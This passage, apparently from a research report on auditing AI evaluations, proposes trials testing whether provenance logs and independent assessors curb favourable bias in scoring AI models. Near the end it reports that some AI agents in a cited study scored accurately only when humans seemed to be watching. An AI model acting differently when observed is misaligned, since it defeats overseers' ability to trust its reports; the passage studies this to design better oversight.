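None of the studies above tested a provenance log on people who evaluate AI systems or on AI judges. Ojewale and colleagues, who built one, left its effect on behaviour to future research. The case for such logs therefore relies on analogy with studies of advisers, doctors and factory auditors.

A proper field trial would test separately the changes that the Gujarat experiment combined. It would randomly divide evaluations into four groups: one with a log that an outsider reads, one with an assigned assessor with independent pay, one with both, and one with neither. If 29% of ordinary results were falsely favourable, as in Gujarat, and the log halved that share, each group would need about 125 evaluations to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the log alone. The total of 500 is more than all the reports the Belfer Center's researchers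 found over three and a half years.

A laboratory experiment is more practical. Researchers could give professional assessors the hundred transcripts from a test like P-07's, offer half of them a bonus if the model passes, and tell some that a reviewer will read their reasons next to a note of the bonus. If the bonus changed the choice of scoring rules only among those who expected no reviewer, that would be direct evidence that the log affects assessors' choices. Researchers could repeat the experiment thousands of times on an AI judge at very little cost. But Potter and colleagues' agents sometimes scored accurately only when humans seemed to be watching, so researchers would also have to test judges given no sign that anyone would read the log.
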